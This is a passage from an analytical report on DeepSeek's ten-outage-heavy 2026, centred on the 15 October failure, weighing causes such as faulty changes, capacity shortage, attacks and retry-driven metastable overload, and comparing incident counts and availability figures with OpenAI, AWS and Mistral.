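Engineers constantly change a large online service by installing new versions, adjusting settings and moving traffic between machines, and any of these changes can break something. One of the telecoms specialist's first suggestions was a mistake in making such a change. The AI cloud executive who spoke to The Paper said that the quality of a company's operations is usually the biggest factor unless a fault comes from outside.

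The standard protection is a staged rollout. Engineers first put a new version on a small share of the machines, perhaps 1%, and compare its errors and response times with those of the old version. If it works, they extend it to 10%, then to half, then to the rest. A version that fails every request would affect 1% of users at the first stage instead of all of them.

The other protection is rollback, or returning to the previous version. It is quick if the old version is still loaded on some machines, because engineers only have to redirect traffic. It takes longer if they have to reload a very large model, and it may not work if the new version has changed stored data into a form the old one can't read. Staged rollout can also miss faults that appear only at full scale, as OpenAI discovered, and a company can't try a change on 1% of a component that has only one copy.

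The cloud executive argued that a model company needs all of this, along with a test environment, a separate environment for final checks, control over traffic and written procedures, and thought that what DeepSeek had was probably incomplete. Tian Feng said in the same article that research and training set the pace at DeepSeek, and that the people who keep the service running have to catch up.

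Both criticisms are plausible for a company that was trying to hire about 150 back-end engineers at once, but they are inferences from the outage and from DeepSeek's habits. Neither commentator identified a change that DeepSeek made on 15 October.

The time of day is weak evidence that a change was to blame. Operators prefer to make risky changes when few people are using the service, and 8:11 is near the end of DeepSeek's quiet period. A change made overnight could have gone unnoticed until traffic began to rise. But a shortage would also begin to show then, so the timing is little help in telling a faulty change from a shortage.

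DeepSeek took hours to report a fix after locating the cause, which counts against the theory that a change was to blame, because engineers who have just made a change usually know what to undo. After a bad update, a company might also be expected to promise better testing and more gradual releases, but DeepSeek promised to remove dependencies. A bad change could still have triggered the outage if it broke a component that had no spare.

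### Do outages announce new models?

Many DeepSeek users believe that an outage means a new model is coming. DoNews reported that people were speculating about a "V5" on the morning of 15 October, and that some took a new Bilibili video account for DeepSeek Harness, the company's software for running AI agents, as a sign of it. DoNews found no official evidence of a connection. Opening a video account puts no load on DeepSeek's machines, and the company had been using Harness in its published model tests since the summer.

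Caixin's *DeepSeek Goes Out for 10 Hours Amid China's AI Demand Surge* (2026) reported that developers had also speculated in March that engineers were updating the system for a rumoured new model. Other guesses it reported were changes to the back-end systems and a surge of users. The new model, V4, appeared 25 days later.

Preparing a release could plausibly cause an outage, because engineers have to load the new model onto machines, test it and reroute traffic, and any of these steps can cause faults. But Tian told The Paper that much of the pattern of outages before releases was hindsight. DeepSeek releases something every month or two, so anyone who looks a few weeks past an outage will probably find a release.

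The arithmetic supports Tian, because a guess that a new model is coming "soon" would often be right by chance. If releases came exactly 45 days apart, an outage on a random day would have a 31% chance of falling within the two weeks before a release, and a 62% chance within the four weeks before. With a release every 30 days, the four-week figure would be 93%.

The updated V4.1 Flash came out two days after the outage. A shorter gap between an outage and the next release is stronger evidence that the two are linked. With 45 days between releases, only about 4% of random outages would fall in the two days before one, and 16% in the week before. A comparison with the year's other outages and releases is needed to check whether the timing was a coincidence.

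DeepSeek's change log lists seven releases between January and mid-November 2026: the V4 preview on 24 April, the finished V4 Flash on 31 July, V4 Pro on 13 August, an experimental vision model on 21 August, V4.1 Flash on 10 September, its update on 17 October, and a set of search, file and voice tools for developers on 13 November. The table compares these releases with 14 outages and slowdowns, excluding those known to have lasted only a few minutes. Several dates come from services that monitor other companies' status pages, including IsDown (*DeepSeek API 异常(DeepSeek API Abnormal)*, 2026) and Pingoru (*DeepSeek incident*, 2026).

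| Incident in 2026 | Services | Next release | Days until release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Chat, API | 24 April | 77 | DeepSeek |
| 28 February | Chat | 24 April | 55 | IsDown |
| 10 March | Chat | 24 April | 45 | Pingoru |
| 30 March (date of report) | Chat | 24 April | 25 | Caixin |
| 31 March | Chat, API | 24 April | 24 | IsDown |
| 20 April | Chat | 24 April | 4 | IsDown |
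| 22 April | API | 24 April | 2 | IsDown |
| 8 May | Chat, API | 31 July | 84 | IsDown |
| 14 or 15 September | Web, API | 17 October | 33 or 32 | Phoenix Tech, Liu |
| 2 October | Chat, both APIs | 17 October | 15 | Wallstreetcn |
| 12 October | Chat, V4.1 Flash API | 17 October | 5 | Wallstreetcn |
| 15 October | Chat, both APIs | 17 October | 2 | Caixin |
| 3 November | Chat, both APIs | 13 November | 10 | Phoenix Tech |
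| 7 November | Chat, both APIs | 13 November | 6 | EconoTimes |

Five of the 14 incidents came in the week before a release. About one day in eight fell in such a week during the months that the table covers, so about two incidents would be expected there by chance. The excess gives the users' theory a little support, but the five incidents may amount to only three separate cases, because the two in April may have had a common cause, as may those of 12 and 15 October. The list is also incomplete. It has no incidents from June to August, so it cannot be used to test the theory against the releases of 31 July, 13 August and 21 August.

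The April faults are the best case for a real connection between outages and releases. Chat had a fault for about three and a half hours four days before V4 appeared, and the API failed for about an hour two days before. V4 was a new generation of models, and preparing it must have involved a lot of work on the live service. The October release was much smaller. It improved a model that DeepSeek was already running, and kept the same price and the same way of calling it. Users who had expected V5 got this update instead.

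An outage in September shows how easily a coincidence can be mistaken for a cause. DeepSeek's cancelled plan to send V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash was due to take effect at noon on 14 September (TechNode, 2026). Phoenix Tech reported a three-hour outage of web and API services that same day. If the switch had gone ahead, a mistake in it would seem an obvious cause. Liu also dates the outage to 15 September. Engineers might still have been changing the routing around then, but the matching date is not evidence that they were.

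### An attack

DeepSeek has blamed attackers for trouble with its service before. On 27 January 2025, it posted an incident on its status page that stayed open for 12 days. Less than three hours after the first update, DeepSeek wrote that it was limiting new registrations because of "large-scale malicious attacks", according to the copy in IsDown's *DeepSeek 网页/API 性能异常(DeepSeek Web/API Degraded Performance)* (2025). Existing users could still log in. The company repeated the message the next day.

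The simplest way to attack a service like this is to flood it with requests from many computers at once, so that real users can't get through. The result looks much like ordinary overload. Operators respond by filtering out suspicious traffic and tightening limits, which can also block real users.

Some details of the 15 October outage are consistent with a flood attack. Chat, which is free to use, was hit harder than the APIs, which require a paid account. DoNews reported that some users were also told they were writing too frequently, which might happen if DeepSeek had tightened its limits. But ordinary users pressing "retry" could trigger the same message, and DeepSeek had commercial reasons to protect its API customers first, whatever the cause.

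The main evidence against an attack is that DeepSeek did not report one in its status updates or its apology. In January 2025, it reported an attack within hours. It had an incentive to do the same in October 2026, because customers tend to forgive an attack more readily than an internal failure. It could have had reasons to stay silent, such as an investigation or concern about its planned share listing. But its promise to remove single-point dependencies would be an odd response to a flood of hostile traffic, unless the flood had knocked out one vulnerable component.

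Liu Xingliang of DCCI told China News Jingwei that there was not enough information to judge whether an attack or a security or compliance problem was involved. Liu warned in particular against drawing conclusions from the length of the outage, because a chatbot depends on a complex system and a failure at any key point can affect users even if the model itself is fine. Liu's warning is a good answer to an AI company employee in the same article, who had cited the length of the outage in pointing to a cloud partner.

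Liu's advice to wait for DeepSeek's own account is sensible on the day of an outage, but it helps only if the company discloses something useful. Even in its January 2025 statement, DeepSeek did not describe the attacks or say how much of the traffic was hostile, and about a week later it cited a shortage of servers.

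## Why the repair took almost four hours

On 15 October, DeepSeek applied a fix 3 hours 43 minutes after locating the cause. In three earlier incidents, that took less than half an hour.

| Incident | Cause "identified" | Fix announced | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2025 | 17:18 | 17:29 | 11 minutes |
| 6 May 2026 | 11:53 | 12:04 | 11 minutes |
| 8 May 2026 | 17:32 | 18:01 | 29 minutes |
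| 15 October 2026 | 9:06 | 12:49 | 3 hours 43 minutes |

The December times come from DeepSeek's notice, and those for 8 May come from Pingoru's copy of the status page, converted to Beijing time. DeepSeek did not announce the 6 May fix separately, so the table uses the time it declared the incident over. The closest comparison is 8 May, when DeepSeek listed both chat and the API as unavailable and restored them in 33 minutes. The chat outage in March, by contrast, lasted ten hours.

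On both days in May, the first update in the record was "identified". Either engineers had found the cause before anyone posted, or staff sometimes use that label as a routine opening. On 15 October, staff posted "investigating" first and changed it to "identified" 55 minutes later, so the change probably reflected some progress.

Chat's status worsened to fully interrupted at 9:08, two minutes after the diagnosis. DeepSeek has not confirmed whether this was part of the repair, the fault was spreading, or the earlier status had been wrong.

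A service can get worse after its engineers know what is wrong. OpenAI's outage of December 2024 began with a faulty monitoring program. Engineers identified the root cause at 3:16 pm, but the worst disruption came at 3:40 pm. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* explains that the services had stored copies of one another's network addresses, so they kept working until those copies expired. Because the overload had locked engineers out of the controls, they tried three remedies at once: shrinking the clusters, blocking requests to the overloaded management software and giving that software more machines. Full recovery came 4 hours 22 minutes after the diagnosis, compared with 3 hours 58 minutes at DeepSeek.

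### Restarting a model service

Tian Feng, the research institute head who had linked the outage to thin spare capacity, told The Paper that DeepSeek's diagnosis was not slow and that the bottleneck was the repair. Tian compared restarting a large model to a small product release, because engineers have to load the model, warm it up and let traffic back in gradually. DeepSeek has not said whether it restarted any models that morning.

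The first step is to copy the model's parameters, or weights, from storage into the memory of the processor cards. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek stores most of them in half a byte each, so one copy takes up at least 800 gigabytes. V4.1 Flash is smaller, with 552 billion parameters in its main body and another 196 billion in lookup tables (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). If DeepSeek uses half a byte per parameter for the main body and a full byte for the tables, a copy takes up a little under 500 gigabytes.

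A single copy of V4 Pro should load in 80 seconds at 10 gigabytes a second, a plausible speed for a well-equipped server. Loading takes much longer when many machines load from the same place at once. If 100 copies share a connection that carries 50 gigabytes a second, loading takes about 27 minutes. If the connection carries only 10, it takes more than two hours. These speeds are only illustrations, and DeepSeek could avoid this delay by keeping the weights on each server's own disks. But OpenAI ran into this problem in December 2024. Some of its clusters kept having problems after engineers regained control because many services were trying to download what they needed at the same time.

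Next comes the warm-up. The software reserves memory and prepares its calculation routines for the cards it is running on, and engineers send test requests to check the answers. The machines also have to find one another. A text request needs both the reading and the writing machines, so restarting only one of those groups does not bring the service back. (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a third group for processing images.)

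Finally, engineers open the gateway in stages, perhaps to 5% of traffic, then 20%, then all of it. They must confirm that the service is stable at each level, because a full morning's demand could crash machines that have just started. This stage can be slow. After a large outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025, engineers began relaxing their limits on incoming requests at 11:23 am and finished at 1:50 pm.

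DeepSeek declared its service restored only 15 minutes after announcing the fix. If it reopened the service in stages, it probably completed most of them before 12:49. In that case, some users might have regained access earlier than others, but at 11:49 Liu was still reporting that every message to the chatbot returned an error.

### Cold caches

After a restart, a service may also have to rebuild its cache. Tian said that if the outage had affected the cache, the share of text found there would drop after recovery, and the extra computation would strain the service again.

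DeepSeek's design limits this danger. The main cache is on a separate storage system, so restarting the model's machines does not erase it. A restart could erase only the short-lived part of the cache, which is in the machines' own memory. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, that part covers the most recent stretch of each conversation and takes up 10% of each server's ordinary memory.

When that part is missing, V4.1 Flash reprocesses a short window of text to make an approximate replacement. An exact replacement would require reprocessing 40 times as much text, because the model has 40 layers and each depends on the one below. Prompts average 98,000 tokens and 97.2% of text is already in the cache, so a typical request has about 2,700 new tokens. If the window is 128 tokens, as it was in V4, the approximate replacement adds about 5% to the number of tokens the model must process.

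An ordinary restart of V4.1 Flash should therefore not cause the second blow Tian described. That would require damage to the main cache, the connection to it or the records of what it contains. Even if the share of incoming text found in the cache fell only from 97.2% to 90%, the reading machines would have to process 10% of the text instead of 2.8%, more than three and a half times as much.

### How retries prolong an overload

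While a service is failing, people press "retry" and software resends its failed requests. Tian pointed out that DeepSeek was repairing its service during the morning peak, when these retries could multiply the traffic.

Suppose a service that can normally complete 100 requests a second receives 80 new ones a second. Its cache then loses some of its contents, so each request takes more work and capacity falls to 60. Capacity on DeepSeek's reading machines would fall this much if the share of text in the cache dropped from 97.2% to just 95.3% or so. Without retries, 60 requests a second would succeed and 20 would fail.

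Now suppose users or their software retry each failed request up to three times, and let *p* be the chance that any one attempt fails. Each second there are 80 first attempts, 80*p* second attempts, 80*p*² third attempts and 80*p*³ fourth attempts. A request is lost only if all four attempts fail, so the service completes 80(1 − *p*⁴) requests a second. It can complete only 60, so *p*⁴ = 1/4 and *p* is about 0.71. That gives about 80, 57, 40 and 28 first, second, third and fourth attempts a second, and the total load settles near 205.

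The retries have not increased the number of people who get an answer. The service still completes 60 requests a second, and 20 still fail even after retrying. But 71% of attempts now fail, up from 25%, and the gateway receives more than 2.5 times the original traffic.

If engineers restore capacity to 100, this overload clears without further help. The service then completes more requests than the number of new ones arriving, so fewer are left to retry. The load falls from 205 to about 170, 142, 118 and 98 over successive rounds of retries. Every attempt then succeeds, and the load returns to 80. With ten seconds between retries, this would take less than a minute.

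An overload can itself reduce capacity, because machines may spend their time on abandoned requests or on producing error messages. Brooker (2021) points out that a service can stay in that state indefinitely without outside intervention.

In the example, suppose the machines can complete 100 requests a second when 100 or fewer arrive, but only 60 when more arrive. Repairing the cache then makes no difference, because the load of 205 keeps capacity at 60, which in turn keeps the load at 205. New demand would have to fall from 80 to about 61 requests a second before total traffic dropped below 100 and the service recovered. After that, it could handle 80 again.

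This could answer one objection to the shortage theory, which is that the outage did not return during the afternoon peak. A service stuck in an overload could fail all morning, recover when demand dropped at lunchtime, and then handle a busy afternoon on the same machines.

The retry theory fits less well if DeepSeek switched chat off on purpose at 9:08. A gateway can reject a request with very little work, so chat users pressing "retry" would have put almost no load on the machines behind it. Retries could still have kept the APIs overloaded or overwhelmed the gateway, but they would not explain why chat stayed unavailable for more than three and a half hours.

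### Failures that outlast their trigger

Researchers call this kind of failure metastable. A temporary event, the trigger, overloads a system, and a sustaining effect keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. In the example, the damaged cache is the trigger and the retries are the sustaining effect, made worse by the machines' loss of capacity under load. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) explains that the standard account has four classes of metastable failure, because the trigger and the sustaining effect can each add work or reduce capacity.

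Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of the failures in their main table. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' mistakes or hidden software bugs, and about 35% of the incidents involved a surge in demand. In more than 55% of cases, operators recovered by directly reducing the load, for example by refusing requests.

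The study also explains why companies run systems that can fail like this. A database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache answers nine in ten of them. Adding a cache is far cheaper than buying ten times as many databases, but if the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle. DeepSeek relies on its cache even more heavily.

The AWS outage of October 2025 shows how long the effects can last. At 11:48 pm on 19 October, a software fault erased the network address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, engineers found the source of the problem at 12:38 am and had restored the address by 2:25 am.

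That did not end the outage. AWS also rents out virtual computers through a service called EC2, and one of EC2's internal systems keeps a short-term registration, or lease, for every physical server. Many leases expired while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the renewals timed out and went back into the queue. AWS called this "congestive collapse". At 4:14 am engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back at 5:28 am, just over three hours after the original fault was gone. A backlog in the network settings then followed, and EC2 did not recover fully until 1:50 pm.

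DeepSeek's repair could have gone the same way. Engineers might have found the original fault by 9:06, corrected it well before noon, and spent the rest of the time on its effects. But the evidence for this is circumstantial. The outage lasted 4 hours 52 minutes, and Huang and colleagues found that 35% of the metastable failures with a known duration lasted 4 to 10 hours, the most common range. They took their cases from incidents serious enough for a public report, though, and those tend to be long whatever the cause.

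Metastable failures are also rare, because ordinary safeguards deal with the vast majority of faults, according to *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, a paper by staff at a very large cloud company. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) agrees, but adds that they are a surprisingly common cause of widely reported cloud outages. Both can be true because a fault that clears by itself rarely makes the news. DeepSeek's outage did make the news, so it is more likely than an average fault to have been a metastable failure.

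### Evidence from the length of the repair

Tian said that recovery time depends on whether the fault also affects the tools engineers need to fix it, and on how much traffic arrives while they work. OpenAI's lockout is a clear example of the first factor. Traffic certainly made conditions harder at DeepSeek, where the repair ran through the whole 9:00 to 12:00 peak.

Tian's description of a slow restart is less convincing as a full explanation. On 8 May, when DeepSeek was already running the V4 models, including V4 Pro, it restored chat and the API after a complete outage in 33 minutes. Either it could reload its models within that time, or the fault did not require a reload. If DeepSeek restarted its models in October, something else probably made the process much slower, such as a failed shared component, congestion or a first attempt that failed.

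The AI cloud executive who spoke to The Paper put more weight on weak operations. Some of the safeguards the executive thought DeepSeek lacked, such as traffic control and rollback, are also used in repairs. AWS's experience suggests that preparation matters. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from the collapse of its lease system, and its engineers tried several other measures before they limited incoming work, almost two hours after the database returned. After its outage, OpenAI promised emergency access to its controls and regular drills in which engineers rapidly replace an entire cluster.

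A long repair also does not prove that a company is unusually bad at operations. AWS has run large online services for far longer than DeepSeek, and it still needed more than 14 hours to end its outage.

The long repair fits well with the failure of a component that chat and both APIs shared. If there was no spare, engineers had to fix or rebuild it before those services could work again. If it held data, they may also have had to check that the data was intact. It might even have carried the commands they needed for the repair.

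A faulty change or a shortage of machines explains the long repair less well, because engineers can normally undo a change or refuse some requests quickly. Either could still have led to a long repair if it set off an overload that kept itself going, at least until engineers recognised it.

A fault at a cloud partner would also explain the delay, but no better than a serious fault at DeepSeek itself. An attack could last hours or days, depending partly on the attacker.

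The long repair therefore rules out none of the main explanations, but it makes their simplest versions less likely, such as a short burst of traffic that left no lasting damage or a wrong setting that engineers could correct at once. To narrow them down further, outsiders would need to know when DeepSeek removed the original fault. For its own outage, AWS published both the time it removed the fault and the time of full recovery, but DeepSeek's updates give only the time the whole repair ended.

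## How often DeepSeek fails, and whether that is unusual

Commentators disagreed about whether the October outage was typical of DeepSeek. Wallstreetcn described it as the latest sign of a lasting weakness and a risk that business customers could not ignore. China Newsweek headlined its November article with eight crashes in a month. But an investor in Hong Kong told the magazine that user growth had strained DeepSeek's infrastructure, that nothing was wrong with its technology or business model, and that it urgently needed more capacity. The magazine said other companies probably had the same problem.

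DeepSeek's reliability matters to investors as well as users. The company raised 105.5 billion yuan in October, ahead of a planned share listing, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. Huang Lichong, the president of Huisheng International Capital, told China Newsweek that investors would eventually reconsider that valuation if DeepSeek could not make its service stable.

### The incidents of 2026

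The table lists the incidents of at least half an hour up to 8 May, and nearly all the known incidents since September.

| Start in 2026 (Beijing time) | Services affected | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February, 15:23 | Chat, API | 1 h 18 min |
| 28 February, 14:40 | Chat | 50 min |
| 5 March, 11:50 | Chat | 44 min |
| 10 March, 14:54 | Chat | 1 h 16 min |
| 29 March, 21:35 | Chat | 1 h 47 min |
| 30 March, 00:20 | Chat | 10 h 13 min |
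| 31 March, 17:02 | Chat | 1 h 3 min |
| 20 April, 20:40 | Chat | 3 h 28 min |
| 22 April, 18:23 | API | 1 h 3 min |
| 8 May, 17:32 | Chat, API | 33 min |
| 15 September, about 02:53 | Web, API | About 3 h |
| 2 October | Chat, both model APIs | About 2 h |
| 12 October (two incidents) | Chat and V4.1 Flash API in one of them | Under 20 min each |
| **15 October, 08:11** | **Chat, both model APIs** | **4 h 52 min** |
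| 20 October | Search | Under 20 min |
| 27 October, 15:07 | V4 Pro API | Under 20 min |
| 3 November, 16:58 | Chat, both model APIs | 1 h 50 min |
| 7 November, 15:11 | Chat, both model APIs, search | 45 min |
| 15 November, 00:53 | Chat | 22 min |
| 25 November, 09:20 | V4 Pro API | 3 min |
| 1 December, 15:17 | Developer platform | 14 min |
| 4 December, 06:29 | Chat | 6 min |
| 5 December, 07:10 | Search API | 11 min |

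The entries up to 8 May come from Pingoru's *DeepSeek Outage History*, which copied them from DeepSeek's status page. Later entries come from press reports and three monitoring sites: outages.live, IsAIDownNow and IncidentHub's *Is DeepSeek Down?*. These sites use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), eight hours behind Beijing, so they date some incidents a day earlier.

The time difference probably also explains why the press gave two dates for the September failure. According to Outage.Report's *Is DeepSeek down?*, which collects complaints from users, it began at 18:53 UTC on 14 September, which was 02:53 on the 15th in Beijing.

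The table's lengths for four incidents are estimates: two on 12 October, one on 20 October and one on 27 October. On 7 November, Outages.live gave the median length of the incidents it had recorded since 2 October as 15 minutes, and a week later it gave 16 minutes. Given the lengths of the other incidents, those medians are possible only if each of the four lasted less than about 20 minutes.

DeepSeek's longest failure of the year began on the night of 29 March, when chat failed for 1 hour 47 minutes, recovered, and failed again 57 minutes later. DeepSeek announced a fix at 01:24, went back to investigating at 02:16, and did not announce another fix until 09:13. It declared the incident over at 10:33 on Monday morning. People in China were asleep for most of those ten hours, and the API stayed up. The October outage was half as long, but it lasted a whole working morning and also affected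 companies that had built products on DeepSeek's models.

### Why the counts differ

On 15 October, Yicai Global counted at least 10 incidents since the start of the year. Wallstreetcn reported at least 18 large failures, citing statistics from an unnamed source. Caixin counted 13 since the beginning of September.

None of these figures is a total for the year. Pingoru lists 16 incidents between 3 February and 8 May, so adding Caixin's 13 gives 29 by 15 October. That sum excludes any incidents between 9 May and the end of August, when Pingoru was no longer checking.

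The lowest count, at least 10, probably leaves out slowdowns, although Yicai Global described it as including them. Phoenix Tech also gave a figure of at least 10, on 3 November, counting only large failures and treating degraded performance as a separate, more frequent problem. Counting incidents by the titles DeepSeek gave them roughly reproduces the figure. Six between February and May had titles saying that a service was "not available" or "abnormal", and Caixin counted four partial interruptions from September to 15 October. This method would exclude the ten-hour failure in March, because DeepSeek described it as abnormal "performance". The figure could also have been reached another way, since ten incidents had already lasted more than half an hour by 8 May.

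The eight crashes in a month that China Newsweek reported are all the incidents listed on DeepSeek's status page from 2 October to 3 November. They include a slowdown of about three minutes on 8 October and the search fault on 20 October, which many users would not have noticed. Five of the eight lasted less than about 20 minutes.

A change to the status page also makes the spring and autumn hard to compare. In the spring, DeepSeek reported on two services, chat and the API. By the autumn the page had a separate line for each model's API, and DeepSeek later reported faults in search and the developer platform too. A company that reports on more services will record more incidents even if its systems are no less reliable.

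### What the availability figures mean

According to DeepSeek's status page, as cited by China Newsweek, the V4.1 Flash API was available 99.46% of the time from August to October, and the V4 Pro API 99.74%. Over those 92 days, that amounts to about 11.9 hours of downtime for V4.1 Flash and about 5.7 hours for V4 Pro.

A 99.9% uptime target, common for paid cloud services, would allow 2.2 hours of downtime over the same period. If all 4 hours 52 minutes of the October outage counted against both APIs, the outage made up about 41% of V4.1 Flash's downtime and 85% of V4 Pro's.

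These shares assume that DeepSeek counts partial interruptions in full and that the V4.1 Flash figure covers all 92 days. Either assumption may be wrong. In the spring, Pingoru identified the status page's software as Atlassian's Statuspage, which by default counts a partial outage at 30% of its length and ignores degraded performance. DeepSeek may have changed its software or settings since then. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 10 September, so the figure for that model either includes its predecessor or covers only 52 days.

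| Method | V4.1 Flash: total downtime | Share from 15 October | V4 Pro: total downtime | Share from 15 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 days, outage counted in full | 11.9 h | 41% | 5.7 h | 85% |
| 92 days, outage counted at 30% | 11.9 h | 12% | 5.7 h | 25% |
| From 10 September, outage counted in full | 6.7 h | 72% | Not applicable | Not applicable |

DeepSeek must have counted at least one of the outages of 2 and 15 October only in part in its V4 Pro figure. Both affected V4 Pro, and together they lasted almost seven hours, more than the 5.7 hours of downtime that the percentage implies. DeepSeek may have weighted partial interruptions, or V4 Pro may have failed later than the other services on 15 October. If DeepSeek weighted partial interruptions at 30%, customers had trouble for much longer than the percentages imply, up to 40 hours for V4.1 Flash and 19 for V4 Pro.

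China Newsweek converted the percentages into 47.3 hours of downtime a year for V4.1 Flash and about 22.8 for V4 Pro. This assumes that every quarter will be as bad as one that contained a five-hour outage. Without that outage, and with the remaining downtime still counted in full, the same method gives about 28 hours a year for V4.1 Flash and 3.5 for V4 Pro. The magazine also put the 47 hours next to the eight crashes in a subheading, as if the crashes had lasted that long, when together they lasted less than ten hours.

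Neither percentage covers the chatbot, the service most people use. From the start of February to 8 May, Pingoru lists incidents affecting chat for about 22 hours in total and the API for less than four. If all of that time is counted as downtime, availability was about 99.0% for chat and 99.8% for the API. Some of the chat incidents were only slowdowns, and the one on 20 April affected a single mode, so 99.0% is a low estimate. Chat was still clearly less reliable than the API in the spring, although more than half of its lost time came from the two failures that began on the night of 29 March.

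### Faults in the monitoring sites

Most third-party monitors copy DeepSeek's status page, so they aren't an independent check on it. Two monitors may agree only because they copied the same entry, and some make errors of their own.

The worst case is Pingoru's *Is DeepSeek down?*, which listed DeepSeek as operational, with 100.00% uptime over the previous 90 days, but dated the last check to 172 days earlier. Pingoru had recorded an incident on 8 May, so the last check was on or after that day, and the page dates from 27 October or later. Its 90 days must therefore have included the five-hour outage. Pingoru had counted days without data as uptime.

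APIStatus.watch's *Is DeepSeek Down?* gave a "90-day" uptime of 99.35% on 12 October, based on ten days of data. That would mean about 94 minutes of downtime. On the same day, the site's *DeepSeek outage history* listed only ten minutes of downtime and gave an uptime of 99.92% for the month. The site started tracking DeepSeek on 3 October, so it missed the two-hour failure on 2 October. It also published a response time of about three seconds, but this was for DeepSeek's status page, not its models.

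Other monitors get lengths wrong or leave incidents out. IncidentHub lists the failures of 3 and 7 November as lasting about one minute each, while outages.live lists them as 110 and 45 minutes. Outages.live has no incidents from September, even though its 90-day record should reach back that far and Caixin's count implies there were about eight. Outage.Report recorded only one incident in a year.

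The causes given on these sites need even more caution. IsDown's *DeepSeek Outage History* attributes the shorter failure on 29 March to an overloaded server. DeepSeek, in updates copied by Pingoru, said only that it had identified "the issue". IsDown may have taken the explanation from users, who had been getting "server busy" messages.

### Comparison with other AI companies

Short faults are common in this industry. The French developer Mistral AI logged five between 18 and 26 November 2025, all affecting the interface that generates text. They lasted between 1 minute 44 seconds and about 22 minutes, and totalled 46 minutes. DeepSeek's five incidents between 15 November and 5 December 2026 totalled 56 minutes across four services. On this evidence, DeepSeek's record for those three weeks alone does not look unusual.

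Other companies have had longer failures too, such as OpenAI's outage in December 2024. On 29 May 2026, some OpenAI users had trouble logging in or creating accounts for 1 hour 45 minutes, according to the company's *Users may encounter issues logging in or creating an account* (2026).

DeepSeek stands out for how often its long failures recurred. In 2026 it had at least four failures lasting about three hours or more, on 30 March, 20 April, 15 September and 15 October. Two of them hit the web service and the API together. A technical expert at a large Chinese company, whom China Newsweek gave the pseudonym Liu Yang, said this combination is so damaging because products that rely on the model stop working for as long as it lasts. A morning without service counts as one incident, just as a three-minute slowdown does, but only the longer failure is likely to make a customer look for another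 supplier.

This does not show that DeepSeek is less reliable than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. To rank them fairly, we would need availability figures from all four for the same three months. Even those would be only roughly comparable, because each company chooses what to measure and what counts as a failure. For example, OpenAI described its login trouble as "degraded performance", although a user who cannot log in has no service. OpenAI also warns that availability may vary with a customer's subscription and the model and features they use.

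The way a company groups its services can greatly affect its availability percentage. Suppose a company runs five services and one of them fails completely for ten hours in 90 days. That service has an availability of 99.54%, about the same as V4.1 Flash, but the average for all five is 99.91%. DeepSeek's separate figures for each model are more informative than an average, but they could make the company look worse than a competitor that has the same number of failures and publishes only an average.

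DeepSeek therefore had a bad autumn by the standards of a paid service, as its critics say, since even V4 Pro had more than twice the downtime that a 99.9% uptime target allows. It is unclear whether its competitors did better.

### Do the failures follow working hours?

If a shortage of machines causes DeepSeek's failures, most should begin at busy times. A convenient way to test this is to count how many begin during the company's peak-price hours, 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time, which make up seven of the 24 hours in a day.

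Start times are available for 26 incidents in 2026, including short ones in the spring that the table leaves out. Sixteen began in the peak hours, compared with the seven or eight expected if incidents began at random. Even if incidents on the same day or night are counted as one, the probability of such a large excess occurring by chance is less than 1%. None of the 26 began between noon and 14:00.

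This does not prove that demand is the cause. Engineers also work in those hours and take lunch when DeepSeek's users do, so faults caused by software changes would follow nearly the same pattern. Staff may also notice and report small problems faster during the day, while a ten-minute slowdown at 4:00 might never reach the status page.

The four longest failures, however, all began outside the peak hours, at 00:20, 02:53, 08:11 and 20:40. Each lasted about three hours or more, while the longest failure that began during peak hours lasted 1 hour 50 minutes. If a lack of machines had caused the longest failures, they should have started when traffic was heaviest, though demand from abroad may also keep the machines busy at night. Night-time failures may last longer because fewer engineers are on duty, or because teams save their riskiest changes for quiet hours. Four cases are too few to choose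 between these explanations.

The failure of 2 October also fits poorly with the idea that office work causes the problem, because it came during China's National Day holiday, when most offices were closed. Demand from home users or automated software could still have been high.

### The record since the promised overhaul

Caixin counted 13 incidents between 1 September and 15 October, or one every three or four days. After the outage, DeepSeek promised to overhaul its systems, and it had nine incidents in about the next 50 days, or one every five or six days. The drop is only weak evidence that reliability improved, because chance alone would produce one at least as large about a quarter of the time.

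Two of the nine incidents affected only search, and one affected only the developer platform. The other six involved chat or the model APIs. Counting only those six makes the improvement more noticeable, but Caixin did not publish a list of incidents for the earlier period, so readers cannot filter the earlier count the same way.

The incidents since 15 October have also been shorter. The typical one has lasted less than 20 minutes, compared with about 47 minutes in the spring, and the longest, on 3 November, lasted 1 hour 50 minutes. Some of the difference from the spring may be because DeepSeek now reports more small faults. Three of the four incidents in the first two weeks of October, before the promise, also lasted less than about 20 minutes.

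The most useful measure is how often chat and an API fail together, because that happened on 15 October and an overhaul of shared components should prevent it. They failed together again on 3 and 7 November, when the overhaul had barely begun. On 7 November, DeepSeek announced a fix within about a minute of opening the incident, compared with more than four and a half hours on 15 October. Either engineers had a fix ready or they had been working on the problem before anyone updated the status page.

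DeepSeek had no more joint failures over the next four weeks. It had had six in the eight weeks up to 7 November, so at the same rate about three would have been expected, and the chance of none would have been about one in 20. That figure overstates the evidence for an improvement, because a count that starts just after a failure is bound to begin with a quiet spell. Pingoru's list also shows an earlier, longer gap between joint failures, from 6 February to 6 May, during which chat alone failed repeatedly, once for ten hours.

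The record since 7 November is consistent with an effective overhaul, but four weeks is too short a period to show that one took place. Several more months without a joint failure would be much stronger evidence, especially if DeepSeek released a major new model or traffic rose sharply during that time.

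## What DeepSeek owed its users

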